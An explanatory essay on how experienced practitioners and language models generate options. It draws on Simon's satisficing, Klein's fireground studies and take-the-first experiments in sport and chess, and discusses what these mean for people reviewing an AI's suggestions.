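# How experienced practitioners and language models generate options, and what the difference means for human review

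## Generating options, screening them and reviewing them

Option generation is how a decision-maker comes to consider a possible action. It comes before choice, since a pilot or an engineer can only choose an action that somebody has thought of. An option is an action the decision-maker could take in a given situation, and an option set is all the options that one person or model has produced for that situation. Decision researchers long paid little attention to option generation. It matters more in practice now that people ask language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, what to do, get several suggestions within seconds, and then have to decide which to approve.

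### The textbook decision and what it leaves out

In the textbook account, a decision-maker lists the available actions, scores each by its likely results and takes the one with the highest score. The economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), described this using a set *A* of available actions, a set *S* of possible outcomes, a pay-off function *V(s)* that gives the worth of each outcome *s*, and a probability *Pₐ(s)* that outcome *s* will follow action *a*. The most familiar rule picks the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum of *V(s)* times *Pₐ(s)* over all outcomes. A more cautious rule, max-min, ignores the probabilities and picks the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

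Both rules start from *A* without explaining how anyone arrives at it. Simon therefore added *C*, the subset of *A* that the decision-maker actually considers. Because *C* lies inside *A*, the best action in *C* can be as good as the best action in *A* but never better. If the best possible repair to a machine is worth 10 and the best one anybody has thought of is worth 6, even perfect scoring can only pick the repair worth 6, because scoring ranks the options in *C* without adding any.

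Laboratory work mostly skipped option generation. In *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013) pointed out that experimenters usually give people their options, for instance as a row of buttons, whereas someone who has just missed a train has to work out alone what to do for the next hour. They proposed defining options as mental representations of candidates for goal-directed action. They presented this as a conceptual proposal, but it resolves several difficulties.

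An option need not be feasible. A person who plans to see a painting tomorrow, unaware that the museum will be closed, has generated an option with no chance of success. (Simon's *C* excludes such options because it lies wholly inside *A*.) A guess about causes, such as "the disk is failing", is a hypothesis rather than an option, such as "replace the disk", but a wrong hypothesis can lead to a whole set of useless options. Options also come at different levels of detail. "Rent a cottage" contains "rent a cottage in France", so the number of options in a set depends on how finely they are divided. Earlier researchers used the word for things as different as a police officer's thought that a suspect has a gun and the spin on a basketball, which makes their results hard to compare. For a language model, which may or may not have anything like a mental representation, the workable equivalent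 is a course of action written out in its output.

### Satisficing and screening

Simon's main objection to the textbook account of choice was that he saw no evidence that people do, or could do, the calculations it requires when a choice is at all complex. His alternative starts by reducing the pay-off to two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. A person selling a house might fix $15,000 as the lowest acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it. Simon soon called this satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best.

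A rational seller would choose $25,000 over $16,000 if both offers were available at once, but Simon pointed out that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Looking for a good option instead of the best one can also save a great deal of effort. Simon estimated that sixteen chess moves from the middle of a game allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. In two positions he tried, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines when he looked for a clearly good move instead of the best one.

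Simon suggested that people raise their threshold when satisfactory options are easy to find and lower it when they are not. Instead of lowering it, a persistent decision-maker can look for more actions to add to *C*. Asking a language model for more ideas is a very easy way to do this, at least if the new ideas are any good.

How well satisficing works depends on the situation. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, surveyed more than sixty years of work and found two separate research traditions. Satisficing typically does worse than optimising under risk, where the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. It can be highly effective under uncertainty, where the decision-maker lacks that information. An emergency repair is usually closer to the second situation.

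Screening means dropping unacceptable options before comparing the rest, or instead of comparing them. It often occurs together with satisficing, but satisficing stops the search at the first acceptable option, while screening a set can leave several options or none. Simon's paper describes a version of screening for choices with several goals that have no common measure, such as a job's salary and climate. The decision-maker sets a minimum for each goal and rejects any option that falls below one, however well it does on the other goals.

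Some screening probably happens too early to observe. Kalis and colleagues noted that people generating options do not list everything they could physically do, such as standing on their heads or buying seven cans of tomatoes. People tend to have partly evaluated an option by the time they think of it. A short option set is therefore hard to interpret, because the person may never have thought of a missing action, or may have ruled it out too quickly to leave a trace.

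### Experience and proven skill

In research on decisions in the field, an experienced practitioner is somebody who does the task for a living and does it well. Skill is hard to establish in most occupations because they have nothing as exact as chess ratings, which are built from wins and losses. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, explains that field researchers usually rely on the judgement of colleagues, backed by a history of successful outcomes. When firefighters agree that a fire would have spread less if a particular captain had been in charge, that captain counts as an expert. This method can separate excellent practitioners from mediocre ones with the same length of service.

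Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, set a stricter test, defining expertise as domain knowledge, gained through experience or training, that leads to superior and reproducible performance. The performance must be reproducible because a few good outcomes may be luck. Reputation and fluent reasoning are not enough because both can exist without performance. An astrologer, for example, may reason with perfect consistency about the stars and still predict nothing. The same warning applies to a well-written answer from a language model.

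Years of service alone satisfy neither test. Larrick and Feiler wrote that high expertise usually requires about ten years or 10,000 hours, though some chess players have become grandmasters in 3,000 hours. They treated long experience as necessary but insufficient, because people stop improving once their work stops challenging them. In medicine, some evidence even suggested that physicians who had been in practice longer gave lower-quality care, which led Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic review*, to set out to examine studies going back to 1966.

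What people learn from experience depends on the environment in which they get it. Kahneman and Klein argued that skilled intuition requires an environment with reliable cues and an adequate opportunity to learn them. They retold the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid and checked them by feeling the patients' tongues with unwashed hands. The hunches kept coming true because the physician was spreading the disease. Skill also varies within one occupation. Auditors may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud much less well, and Kahneman and Klein thought such unevenness was normal. Similarly, an engineer may have dealt with hundreds of slow databases but only one corrupted one. Readers can therefore conclude little from a study that compares a model with "people" unless they know whether those people were experts,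 novices or members of the public, and how the researchers determined this.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, up to thousands of times for a long answer. This is called sampling, and because it usually involves chance, the same question can produce different answers. Developers first train the network to predict an enormous amount of text. People then compare its answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more probable. Developers also reward answers that a program can confirm are correct, such as code that passes its tests. That method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom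 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) noted. Many current models write out their reasoning before the answer, and there they can raise and discard possibilities that never reach the user.

A model generates a list of options by the same process, writing the items in order, so each item depends on the ones before it. The length of the list depends heavily on the wording of the request and on what raters preferred, and may not match the number of workable actions in the situation. Training and tuning also tend to make a model's options similar from one answer to the next.

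### Three forms of review

A reviewer is the person or model that approves, changes or rejects what a model proposes. The reviewer's work depends a good deal on what is submitted for review.

When a software agent asks permission to run a command, the reviewer approves or rejects a single proposal. This is a form of satisficing in which the model searches for an option and the reviewer only judges whether it is good enough. The reviewer has to think of any alternatives, and a reviewer who has none in mind can compare the proposal only with doing nothing.

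When the reviewer chooses from a list, the model supplies *C* and the reviewer compares the options, much as participants do in the traditional laboratory experiment. Kalis and colleagues cited their own experiments, in which decisions between self-generated options differed in both behaviour and brain activity from decisions between options that the experimenter supplied. Someone who chooses well among their own ideas may not choose equally well among a model's. Much also depends on whether the reviewer may reject the whole list or add to it.

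*Checking a finished plan.* Whoever writes a plan makes a choice at each step, but the reviewer usually doesn't see the rejected options. Such plans cover longer and longer stretches of work. The evaluation organisation METR had earlier found that the length of task leading models could complete was doubling every four months, as Newsroom America reported. METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presents evidence that abilities useful for AI research are still growing fast and becoming harder to measure. A reviewer with twenty minutes cannot redo a long task, so they have to decide which choices to check.

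### A hypothetical case: the failing database

Suppose that an online shop's production database, the live one that records customers' orders, begins to fail one evening. New orders stall, requests pile up, and the log shows a few storage errors. A language model with access to the logs and the configuration offers six repairs:

1. Switch to the standby copy of the database.
2. Restore last night's backup onto a new machine.
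3. Roll back the software release that went out that afternoon.
4. Move the database to a larger machine with faster disks.
5. Rebuild the index on the orders table.
6. Stop accepting orders and repair the storage volume.

The engineer on duty has run this database for years and must approve one of the listed actions. The list does not include the one action the engineer would have thought of without it, which is to stop the monthly reporting job that locks the orders table whenever it runs late.

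The number of options generated doesn't show how broad the thinking was. The experienced fireground commanders in Klein's early research also usually generated only one option, so thinking of one action doesn't imply a narrow mind. The list of six is less varied than its length suggests, because the first, second and fourth items all amount to running the database somewhere else.

Perhaps the model had no way of knowing about the reporting job. METR notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that most real work draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge and familiarity with existing code, which its own test tasks leave out by design. If the model couldn't have known about the job, the right answer is missing from its list. Switching to the standby copy might still get orders moving, because it would cut off the job along with everything else, but nobody would learn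 why it had worked until the job next ran late.

Or the storage errors may be the real problem. The engineer thinks of the reporting job first because it caused every case of stalled orders they have seen before. In that case, stopping the job would use up time while the disk got worse, and the right repair to approve would be the sixth, which the engineer would never have considered.

A divergence is a difference between the options a model produces and those a practitioner would produce. When the model lists six repairs but omits the obvious one, the engineer can't tell whether the model is wrong or its list contains something the engineer missed.

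## How experts recognise a situation and arrive at an action

The engineer with the failing database thought of the reporting job at once, without drawing up a list. The recognition-primed decision (RPD) model is one of the best-known explanations of how experienced people do this. According to the model, they recognise the type of situation they face, and a workable action comes to mind along with it. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) derived the model in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* from interviews with fire officers, who rarely saw themselves as choosing between options.

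The three researchers also pointed out that Simon's account of satisficing didn't explain how anyone could be sure of finding a workable option without generating every possibility. In their model, experience is what makes this possible.

### The steps of the model

The process starts with cues, anything the decision-maker can perceive or find out about the scene, such as the colour of the smoke. The cues match what the researchers called a prototype, a pattern the decision-maker has built up from many earlier cases. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) lists four things that come with recognising a situation: goals that are reasonable to pursue, the cues that matter most, expectations about what will happen next, and a typical action.

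A case from the fireground interviews illustrates the goal, cues, expectations and typical action that come with recognising a situation. A commander reached a four-storey apartment building after a report of a basement fire. There was no smoke at the front, but further round the commander found the laundry chute burning and recognised a vertical fire that had only just started. The goal was to put it out before it got out of control, and the most important cue was how far up the chute the fire had climbed. The commander expected the crews to get above it in time. The typical action for a fire moving up a shaft is to put water on it from above, so the commander sent crews with hoses to the upper floors.

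The crews reported that the fire had already passed them. Back at the front, the commander saw smoke coming from under the eaves and concluded that the fire had reached the fourth floor and spread along the corridor. It was now a different type of fire, and the goal became getting people out. The front stairway, which had hardly mattered until then, became the main escape route. The commander thought the fire might spread too fast for everyone to escape, called for a second unit, and told the crews to stop fighting it and search for people. The crews got all the occupants out, but the fire gutted the building.

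The commander's expectations also provided a check on the first reading of the fire. The commander had expected the crews to get above it, so their report that they couldn't suggested that the first reading was wrong. Someone with no expectations would have learned less from the same report.

Once a typical action comes to mind, a decision-maker who is short of time carries it out. One with more time first imagines carrying it out in the present situation (mental simulation), then goes ahead, alters it or drops it for the next most typical action. Either way, they consider one option at a time, so they always have an action ready, whereas somebody who is comparing options can't act on the result until the comparison is finished.

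### When the situation is unclear

Sometimes the cues don't match anything familiar, or events contradict the decision-maker's expectations. In the 1993 version of the model, the decision-maker then reassesses the situation and looks for more information. Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, described this more fully and presented the model in three forms. In the simplest and probably most common form, the decision-maker recognises the situation and acts. In another, they also check the action before carrying it out. In the third, diagnosis, they have to work out what is happening before any action comes to mind.

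One way to do this is to build a story that would explain the available information. If several explanations are possible, the decision-maker may build a story for each and judge which is the most consistent and plausible. In the failing database, a late reporting job would explain the stalled orders but not the storage errors, whereas a failing disk could explain both.

A plausible story can still be wrong. Klein and colleagues discussed an Israeli general deciding what to do about an unidentified aircraft. The general was willing to believe that it was a commercial flight that had gone off course, until it seemed to prepare to land and then fled west. The general tried to imagine a legitimate pilot doing this in good faith, could not, and concluded that the flight was not legitimate. Forcing the plane down then seemed the obvious action. It was a Libyan airliner that had lost its way. Klein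 wrote that even in hindsight it was hard to name a better strategy. But the general had treated a failure to imagine an innocent explanation as evidence that there wasn't one, and the strength of that evidence depends on how well the general could imagine such explanations.

A commander who considers only one action may have first weighed two or three explanations of the situation. A count of how often people compare options does not include that work, because it covers only comparisons between actions.

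### The fireground study

The researchers began in 1985 with the hypothesis that officers under time pressure would compare only two options at a time. They thought this was radical, but later called it too conservative because the officers generally considered just one.

The researchers interviewed 26 fire officers, who had an average of 23 years' experience and a minimum of 12. Each interview lasted about two hours and covered an incident that had been unusual or hard to command, usually from the past year. The officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then reconstructed the timeline and asked what the officer had seen, known and wanted at each decision point, defined as a moment when the officer could have acted differently. The 32 incidents were 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak, with 156 decision points in total.

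At 127 of these points (81%), the officer matched the situation to something familiar and acted on the match. Officers deliberated between options at 18 points (12%). At the other 11 (7%), they faced something unfamiliar and had to construct an option. Officers estimated that they took less than a minute to decide in 78% of cases. The researchers also looked for cases in which an officer chose from options supplied by someone else, as a reviewer does with a language model's list, and found none.

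The researchers had expected officers to talk a lot about particular past fires, but only three of the 127 matches involved one. In one of these, an officer saw a billboard near the roof of a burning apartment building, remembered another billboard that had fallen off a roof, and ordered the crowd to move back. In the other 124, officers drew on a general type of situation. The researchers thought the officers' separate memories had merged after hundreds of house fires.

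A prototype can help even when the situation doesn't fit it. One officer led a crew into a burning house and directed water at what looked like the seat of the fire, at the back, but the water didn't have the expected effect. The officer backed off and tried again, then noticed that the house was getting very hot and very quiet. The officer had no idea what was going on but ordered everybody out. The real fire was in the basement, and the floor collapsed within a minute of the crew leaving.

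The officer attributed the decision to a "sixth sense". The researchers' explanation was that heat, sound and the effect of water normally go together in a house fire, and in this one they did not. The officer gave the order to leave before anyone had diagnosed the problem. If somebody had demanded a reason before approving the order, the officer could have offered very little.

Foam is the first choice for a chemical fire because it smothers the flames. At one chemical plant, however, nearby storage tanks might explode, and the best way to cool them was with water. The researchers, who did not study any novices, thought that a novice might have started with foam, or used foam and water together, which would have diluted the foam and made it ineffective. The commander used water alone, judged from the steam and heat waves coming off the tanks when they were cool enough, then shut off the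 water and applied the foam. This worked, but runoff later seeped into the basement of a neighbouring building and created a new fire hazard, and the commander had to call for more people and equipment.

This kind of skill would be hard to turn into written rules. A rule to get out if the roof is about to collapse is sound, but it only helps somebody who can tell when that is. At a plastics factory, firefighters reported that part of the roof felt spongy. The commander went up to check, because any roof can feel spongy to someone with little experience of roofs, and then ordered everyone off. The same commander knew that smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds once water reaches the seat of a fire. When the smoke stayed dark, the commander concluded that the crew was aiming at the wrong place.

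When officers did deliberate, they usually kept it brief. One officer, who had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned away, chose a hand ladder over the remains of the staircase because the ladder was safer. Officers generally considered only the main options they already had in mind and chose between them by a single criterion, such as safety or time.

### The pumping-station fire

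One very different fire began in midwinter, when an oil tank ruptured at a rural pumping station and produced a wall of flame more than 50 feet high. The site had no water and very little foam, and the wind chill was −40°F. Crews from six small towns had to work together, and none of them had dealt with anything like it. They spent two days trying to work out what to do and a third day just planning. They put the fire out after a week, largely because they brought in consultants who had experience with such fires and immediately saw what to do.

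The researchers counted this fire as three incidents, with 22 decision points. According to their table, the officers deliberated at 8 of these points (36%), compared with 10 of the 134 points in all the other incidents (7%). They constructed new options at another 4. (The report's text gives the deliberated share as roughly 59%, which does not match the table.)

This fits the model, because people who have no prototype for a situation need some other way to find an action. But the fire was also unusual in that the officers often had hours to decide, nobody was clearly in command at first, and the deliberation was almost always in a group. The study can't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from those of having more time and more people.

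### How far to trust the interviews

All of this rests on what officers remembered, in a few cases from more than five years earlier, and they may have compared options without being aware of it. The researchers reduced the risk of leading the officers by asking about deliberation first and looking for other explanations only when they found none. The officers firmly insisted that they had not considered alternatives. Klein and colleagues later argued that the burden of proof lies with anybody who thinks a hidden comparison took place. That is reasonable, but officers may still have ruled out some actions too quickly to notice, as Kalis and colleagues suggested people do.

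How the researchers counted decisions is a more serious problem. Usually the officers could not name any alternative to what they had done. The interviewers then asked about options that a novice might foolishly consider, and sometimes suggested the options themselves. If this produced at least two options, they counted a decision point. An officer who first heard of an alternative from the interviewer could not have weighed it during the fire, so nearly all these cases would have gone into the recognition total. The 81% therefore depends a good deal on how hard the interviewers looked for decisions that the officers didn't think they had made.

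The researchers did not formally test whether two people would classify the same decision in the same way, although colleagues read and criticised each analysis. Their time estimates cover choosing an action but not working out what was happening, which the researchers considered the most important part in many cases. They came across some errors of judgement but did not score whether decisions were right, so the study is evidence of how experienced officers decide but provides little evidence of how good their decisions are.

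Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco said the interviews were a source of hypotheses, not firm evidence for the model. Some later summaries were less careful. In 1997, Klein wrote that the commanders had reported making no comparisons, although the original count includes 18 decisions in which they deliberated between options.

### Experts, novices and harder decisions

A follow-up study compared expert fireground commanders with novices and counted only non-routine command decisions. Klein and colleagues reported its results alongside those of three other studies by Klein's group. Coders classed a decision as comparison if there was any sign that the person had contrasted two options, even briefly, so the last column below is an upper bound on how often people compared options. In a separate check, coders agreed on 87 to 94% of cases.

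| Who decided | Decision points | Recognition | Comparison, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert fireground commanders | 48 | 58% | 42% |
| Novice fireground commanders | 33 | 46% | 54% |
| Wildfire commanders | 110 | 51% | 49% |
| Tank platoon leaders in training | 55 | 42% | 58% |
| Experienced design engineers | 51 | 60% | 40% |

The experts relied on recognition more than the novices did, as the model predicts, but with so few decisions, the gap of 12 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The results for the tank platoon leaders, who were cadets in their first ten days of training, also fit the prediction. However, they were doing a different job from the experienced engineers and fire commanders, so the comparison is rough.

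The drop from 81% in the first study to 58% among the experts in the second is larger than the gap between experts and novices. The first study included trivial decisions, and the second did not. Experienced people may well compare options rarely over a whole incident, most of which is familiar to them. But they seem to compare options fairly often when a decision is difficult, which is also when someone is most likely to ask for a second opinion.

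Time pressure does not seem to be the whole explanation, because the design engineers were under none and still handled 60% of their difficult decisions by recognition. The type of decision mattered too. The wildfire commanders in *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting* (Taynor, Klein and Thordsen, 1990) had an average of 24 years' experience. They used recognition for 56% of decisions about fighting the fire but only 39% of decisions about the organisation, such as whether to relieve somebody of command, which they had probably faced far less often.

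Klein and colleagues concluded from such results that people are more likely to rely on recognition when they are experienced, time is short and conditions keep changing. People are more likely to compare options when the information is abstract or numerical, the problem involves many combinations, different groups disagree, or somebody has to justify the choice. A reviewer who must defend an approval in writing may therefore compare options more than the same person would when doing the job.

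### Other settings

The lowest reported rate of comparing options comes from the US Navy. Klein reported that commanding officers and tactical action officers on AEGIS cruisers, warships with an advanced air-defence system, compared options less than 5% of the time in real anti-air incidents. He also cited research on airline crews handling malfunctions in a realistic simulator, British Army officers in simulated exercises and Navy electronic-warfare technicians. He gave no percentages for these groups, but concluded that decision-makers in all these settings rarely compared options in the textbook way. He was summarising support for his own model in a report meant to show the Army the value of this kind of research, so his list is probably not the most sceptical reading of the evidence.

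To rely less on memory, the British researchers Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) studied fire and rescue incidents using video filmed from the participants' point of view. They coded the footage independently and used it to guide the participants' recollections. The participants' actions differed markedly from the models behind the official guidance. Cardiff University's *Improving decision-making in the emergency services* reports that incident commanders wore the cameras on their helmets and that the firefighters relied on instinct and on experience of similar situations.

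The RPD model broadly predicts this, but so do other accounts of fast decision-making. The researchers then gave commanders a fairly short course in running through a quick mental checklist of goals, expected consequences, and risks against benefits. In simulated incidents, these commanders planned more explicitly, relied less on instinct and were more aware of the situation than those with traditional training. How much experienced people rely on recognition therefore seems to depend on their training as well as the task.

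Groups may behave similarly. Wilkinson (2020), in *Understanding how groups make strategic decisions in emergencies*, analysed video of the senior multi-agency groups that take charge of major emergencies in the UK, filmed during simulated disasters. Official guidance tells these groups to identify options before they act. Some groups concentrated on gathering information and others moved quickly to action, but all rarely considered alternatives. The officers at the pumping station, by contrast, consulted one another and argued fiercely over what to do. Wilkinson did not take the lack of alternatives as a sign of expertise, and recommended bringing in outsiders to challenge the groups' decisions.

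## How good the first option is and what later ones add

The fire officers in Klein's interviews usually took the first workable action they thought of, but the interviewers did not score how good those actions were. Experimenters can score options, typically by stopping a game at a critical moment, asking players what they could do next, and having judges rate the answers. Most of these experiments use chess or ball games, because judges agree reasonably well on what a good move is and players are used to deciding quickly.

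### The take-the-first rule

Take-the-first is the rule of choosing the first option, or one of the first few, that comes to mind. Johnson and Raab (2003), in *Take The First*, proposed it to explain how people decide when they aren't given the options. Musculus, Ruggeri and colleagues, in *A Developmental Perspective on Option Generation and Selection*, break it into a search rule, a stopping rule and a choice rule. Under these rules, options come to mind in order of quality, starting with the best, and the person stops after two or three, then picks one of the earliest, normally the first.

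The proposed mechanism is association. A handball player who sees a gap in the defence thinks of the action they have most often chosen in front of such gaps, and choosing it again strengthens the link. If the player keeps thinking, that action brings related ones to mind, which may be workable but are less strongly linked to the situation. In the RPD model, a workable action also comes to mind first, but take-the-first additionally predicts what happens when people keep generating options.

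If the rule is right, options should get worse from first to last, people should usually choose the first, and people who list more options should make worse final choices. The last prediction is the least obvious, because adding an option can't make the best one on the list any worse. A longer list does harm only if people choose badly from it. The argument is that they will, because later options are worse on average and a longer list contains more of them to pick by mistake.

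### Early results from chess and handball

An early chess experiment supported the idea that good options come first. In *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995) asked players to say aloud each move they were considering. Belling, Suss and Ward (2015) report in *The effect of time constraint on anticipation, decision making, and option generation* that the positions allowed 124 legal moves, of which grandmasters rated 20 acceptable. In 41 cases, the first move a player thought of was one of those 20.

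Belling and colleagues report 64 positions, but a middle-game position usually allows about thirty legal moves, so 64 is more likely to be the number of first moves. If so, players started with an acceptable move 64% of the time. Legal moves picked at random would have been acceptable about 16% of the time.

Johnson and Raab tested take-the-first on 85 handball players of medium skill. The players watched video clips of attacks that froze just before the player with the ball had to act. They named the first option that came to mind, then any others, and finally the one they would choose. Belling and colleagues report that the players usually named two or three options, and that the first was typically better than the rest. Players who named more options tended to make worse final choices. Murphy, Jackson and Williams report in *Informational Constraints, Option Generation, and Anticipation*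 that the players chose their first option about 60% of the time.

These results match all three predictions, but the link between long lists and poor choices is only a correlation. A player who sees an obvious shot may stop there, while one who sees nothing good keeps looking. The difficulty of the situation would then explain both the long list and the poor choice.

Raab and Johnson (2007), in *Expertise-Based Differences in Search and Option-Generation Strategies*, followed 69 handball players (by Belling and colleagues' count) for two years. The expert, near-expert and non-expert groups named the same number of options on average, so the length of a player's list indicated little about their skill, but the groups differed in the quality of their first and final choices. Belling and colleagues wrote that the more skilled players named fewer options, which contradicts Raab and Johnson's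 own report.

Another handball study, *When to blink and when to think*, reports that among 54 players, those who preferred intuition chose faster and better than those who preferred to deliberate. But the experts were also the most intuitive players, so their skill may explain much of the difference.

### Young soccer players and the effect of a time limit

Musculus and colleagues tested 73 boys aged 6 to 13 from a professional soccer academy, four times over a year and a half. The boys watched match clips on a tablet, marked up to six possible actions when the picture froze, and picked the one they thought best. Two coaches rated every action from 1 to 10. The boys' first options averaged 5.23, their second options 3.60 and their third options 2.83.

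The boys picked their first option in 76% of trials, but in about a third of all trials it was the only one they had thought of. When they had listed at least two, they picked the first 63% of the time. A high overall figure can therefore result from people stopping early rather than comparing their ideas and preferring the first.

Musculus and colleagues report that in 44% of the trials with several options, the boys picked the first option although it was not the best. This is hard to reconcile with the falling ratings. They also report that the boys picked the best option in only 24% of these trials. Random picks from lists of these lengths would have found the best option on the list about 43% of the time. The researchers may have been using a stricter standard than the best option on each boy's own list.

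The study also varied how long the boys had to list their options. With 7.5 seconds they listed 1.70 options on average, and the ones they picked scored 5.39. With 30 seconds they listed 2.15, and the ones they picked scored 4.60. This is weak evidence that a longer search does harm, because the boys' first options were also better under the short limit (5.71 against 4.71). They produced those first options in less than a second on average under both limits, and options they listed afterwards can't have made the first one worse. Perhaps the short limit made the boys concentrate, or the short trials happened to use easier scenes.

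In most sports experiments, players name or mark their choice, which may favour quick answers. *Elite Players Invest Additional Time for Making Better Embodied Choices* (2022) describes experiments in which players responded with real movements. The elite players took extra time and chose better.

### Two chess studies with the same four positions

Chess allows a stricter test, because ratings measure skill precisely and chess programs now play far better than any human. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022) tested 34 players, most of them at the European Universities Chess Championship. For each of four positions, players had 15 seconds to write down the best move, another 45 seconds to list other moves worth considering, and then four minutes to calculate before making a final choice. Two grandmasters rated the moves from 1 (a losing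 blunder) to 5 (the best move), taking into account the evaluations of Stockfish, a leading chess program.

The players listed 3.11 moves per position on average. The results differed by skill:

| Group | Players | Average rating | Average move quality | Moves listed | Was the first move better than the later ones? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 10 | 2,506 | 3.75 | 3.58 | Yes |
| Rated 2,000 to 2,399 | 14 | 2,227 | 3.26 | 3.04 | No clear difference |
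| Rated under 2,000 | 10 | 1,659 | 2.60 | 2.75 | No clear difference |

Only the masters showed the decline in quality that take-the-first predicts. Many players in the other two groups did not list a second or third move, so a smaller decline among them could have gone unnoticed. The masters also listed the most moves, though the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Medvegy and colleagues had expected the masters to list slightly fewer than the other groups.

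Across all players, the extra four minutes raised the average quality of the chosen move from 3.05 to 3.36. The masters' choices did not improve, which suggests that their quick moves were already about as good as they could manage. This result is tentative because it is based on ten masters and four positions, and the test of whether the groups benefited differently from extra time fell just short of significance (p = .07).

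In a larger replication, *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) gave the same four positions and time limits to 92 members of the German Chess Association's mailing list. They aimed for players with an average rating below 2,000, to find out how good a player has to be before take-the-first works. Markus Raab helped to devise take-the-first and worked on both chess studies, so the less favourable results can't be attributed to a team hostile to the idea.

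These mostly weaker players listed 2.2 moves per position. They kept their first move as their final choice in 37.3% of cases, and the quality of their moves did not differ significantly by order in the list (p = .159). The first move scored slightly higher on average, so a small advantage may exist. Raab and colleagues took the short lists and the 37.3% as signs that the players relied on take-the-first. That is a generous reading, since the players usually chose a different move in the end, though they had four minutes to change their minds, far longer than a handball player gets.

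The number of moves listed contradicted the prediction more clearly. Raab and colleagues had expected stronger players to list fewer moves, but stronger players listed more. Ratings from the two fastest kinds of online game correlated with the number of moves at 0.23 to 0.44 across the four positions. One likely reason is the 45-second limit, which some participants said was too short. A stronger player probably reads a position faster and has more time left to write moves down. In that case, the count measures speed as well as how many moves a player would want to consider.

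More time seems to have helped these players too. On the grandmasters' scale, their moves averaged 2.32 under time pressure and 2.93 without it. Raab and colleagues concluded that intuitive choices were no worse than deliberate ones, which is hard to reconcile with those averages. The gain from extra time was larger in tactical positions, where a concrete sequence of moves decides the game, than in strategic positions, which call for a long-term plan. Medvegy and colleagues had found the same pattern. A quick first thought is less reliable when a player has to calculate the replies to tell whether a move works.

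Other chess research supports taking more time. Belling and colleagues cite an experiment by Moxley, Ericsson, Charness and Krampe (2012) in which both experts and ordinary tournament players deliberated and found better moves than their first ideas. They also cite Chabris and Hearst (2003), who found that even grandmasters blundered far more often in games played at about one minute per move than at about three. A master's first moves may be very good on average and still include an occasional blunder that a second look would catch.

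### Relevant and irrelevant options

Additional options are a drawback according to take-the-first, but a rival account, long-term working memory, holds that some of them are part of the skill. Ericsson and Kintsch (1995) proposed that experts build a mental model of the present situation and connect it to knowledge in long-term memory. They keep updating this model, and it gives them direct access to several relevant possibilities at once. For instance, a skilled soccer defender who expects a particular pass also knows that the attacker could shoot or dribble, so the defender can react faster if the pass never comes.

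On this account, the number of options matters less than whether they are relevant. Good players should think of more relevant options and fewer irrelevant ones, and both differences should be associated with better performance.

The two accounts were based on different tasks. The handball players chose their own actions, whereas much of the evidence for long-term working memory came from players predicting what an opponent would do. Belling, Suss and Ward (2014), in *Advancing theory and application of cognitive research in sport*, therefore gave the same people both tasks. They tested 19 players from top-level US college soccer and 17 recreational players. Participants predicted the opponent's next action in 12 clips and chose their own in 12 others. At the critical moment, the players on screen disappeared, leaving only the pitch lines and the ball, and participants drew the options they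 had in mind.

The college players predicted the right action in 4.2 of the 12 clips on average, compared with 2.7 for the recreational players. They chose the best action in 4.2 clips, compared with 2.4. The two groups listed about the same number of options when predicting, but the college players listed fewer when choosing, in line with take-the-first. In both tasks, the college players listed more relevant options and fewer irrelevant ones.

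The correlations with performance favoured long-term working memory:

| Correlation with performance | Predicting the opponent's action | Choosing one's own action |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant options listed | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Irrelevant options listed | −0.32 | −0.56 |
| All options listed | 0.12 (not significant) | −0.24 (not significant) |

Counting all options together hides these relationships, because relevant and irrelevant options have opposite effects. A study that finds no effect of list length could have counted useful and harmful additions together.

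The correlations are probably inflated, however, because the same two former college players decided which options were relevant and which action was best. Anyone who listed more of the options they considered relevant was more likely to include the one they considered best. The judges had also seen what happened next in each clip, which may have influenced which threats they considered relevant. Belling and colleagues acknowledged that the judges were only moderately skilled.

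A 10-second time limit did not make either group's choices worse. When players were choosing an action, it led them to drop irrelevant options while keeping the relevant ones. Belling and colleagues found the same in 2015 with 21 recreational players, but 17 of them were the recreational players from the 2014 study, so this result adds little independent support.

In tennis, the right number of options can depend on what a player knows. Murphy and colleagues showed 12 expert and 14 novice players rallies that stopped as the opponent hit the ball, and asked them to mark where it might land. Each rally appeared once as video and once as an animation in which coloured cylinders replaced the players. The animation showed the players' positions and shots but not their body movements. Experts predicted the correct quarter of the court 68% of the time from video and 50% from the animation. Novices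 were correct 39% of the time from video and 38% from the animation.

The experts listed 1.35 relevant options per rally from the animation, which gave them less information, and 0.93 from the video. A long list from an expert may therefore mean that information is missing rather than that the expert is unsure how to do the job.

The tennis players stuck with their first option on 82% of trials, but they often had only one option, as did the young soccer players. Those who listed more options were less accurate, but only with the video, and Murphy and colleagues found no significant relationship within either the expert or the novice group. The overall relationship may therefore partly reflect the difference between experts and novices.

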